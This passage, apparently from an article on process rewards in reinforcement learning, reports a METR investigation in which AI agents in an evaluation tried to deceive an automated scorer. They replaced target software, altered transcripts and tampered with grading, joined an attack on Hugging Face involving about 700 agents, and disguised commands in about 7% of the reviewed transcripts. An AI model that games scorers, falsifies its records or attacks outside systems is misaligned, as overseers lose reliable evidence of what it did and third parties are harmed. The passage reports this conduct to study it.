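Within hours, the agents had worked out how to generate the flag for any task. They believed the automated scorer would read their transcripts and reject a flag obtained the wrong way, so instead of simply submitting it, they looked for ways to deceive the scorer, such as replacing the target software, altering the transcripts or tampering with the grading. The attack on Hugging Face, in which about 700 agents took part, grew out of this work. METR concluded that the main motive for the attack seemed to be understanding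 how the scorer worked, not stealing the answers.

As far as METR could establish, OpenAI had never implemented the check that the agents expected, and the generated flags would have been accepted. Because the agents expected a check on their method, they worked on faking the method. They successfully disguised some of their commands in roughly 7% of the transcripts the investigators evaluated, always on a small scale. This matters for process rewards because a score for how an agent reached its result is only as reliable as the record it is based on, and a capable agent may be able to change that record.

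The incident doesn't show that dense rewards or long credit horizons produce such agents. It happened during an evaluation, and METR did not examine the earlier incidents in training or attribute the behaviour to any method of assigning credit. There was also too much material to read, so the investigators relied heavily on AI tools that they describe as often unreliable. According to The Decoder, METR wants future investigators to examine whether particular reinforcement learning runs reinforced the misbehaviour. They would need to know what rewards those runs used and how training passed them back to earlier steps.
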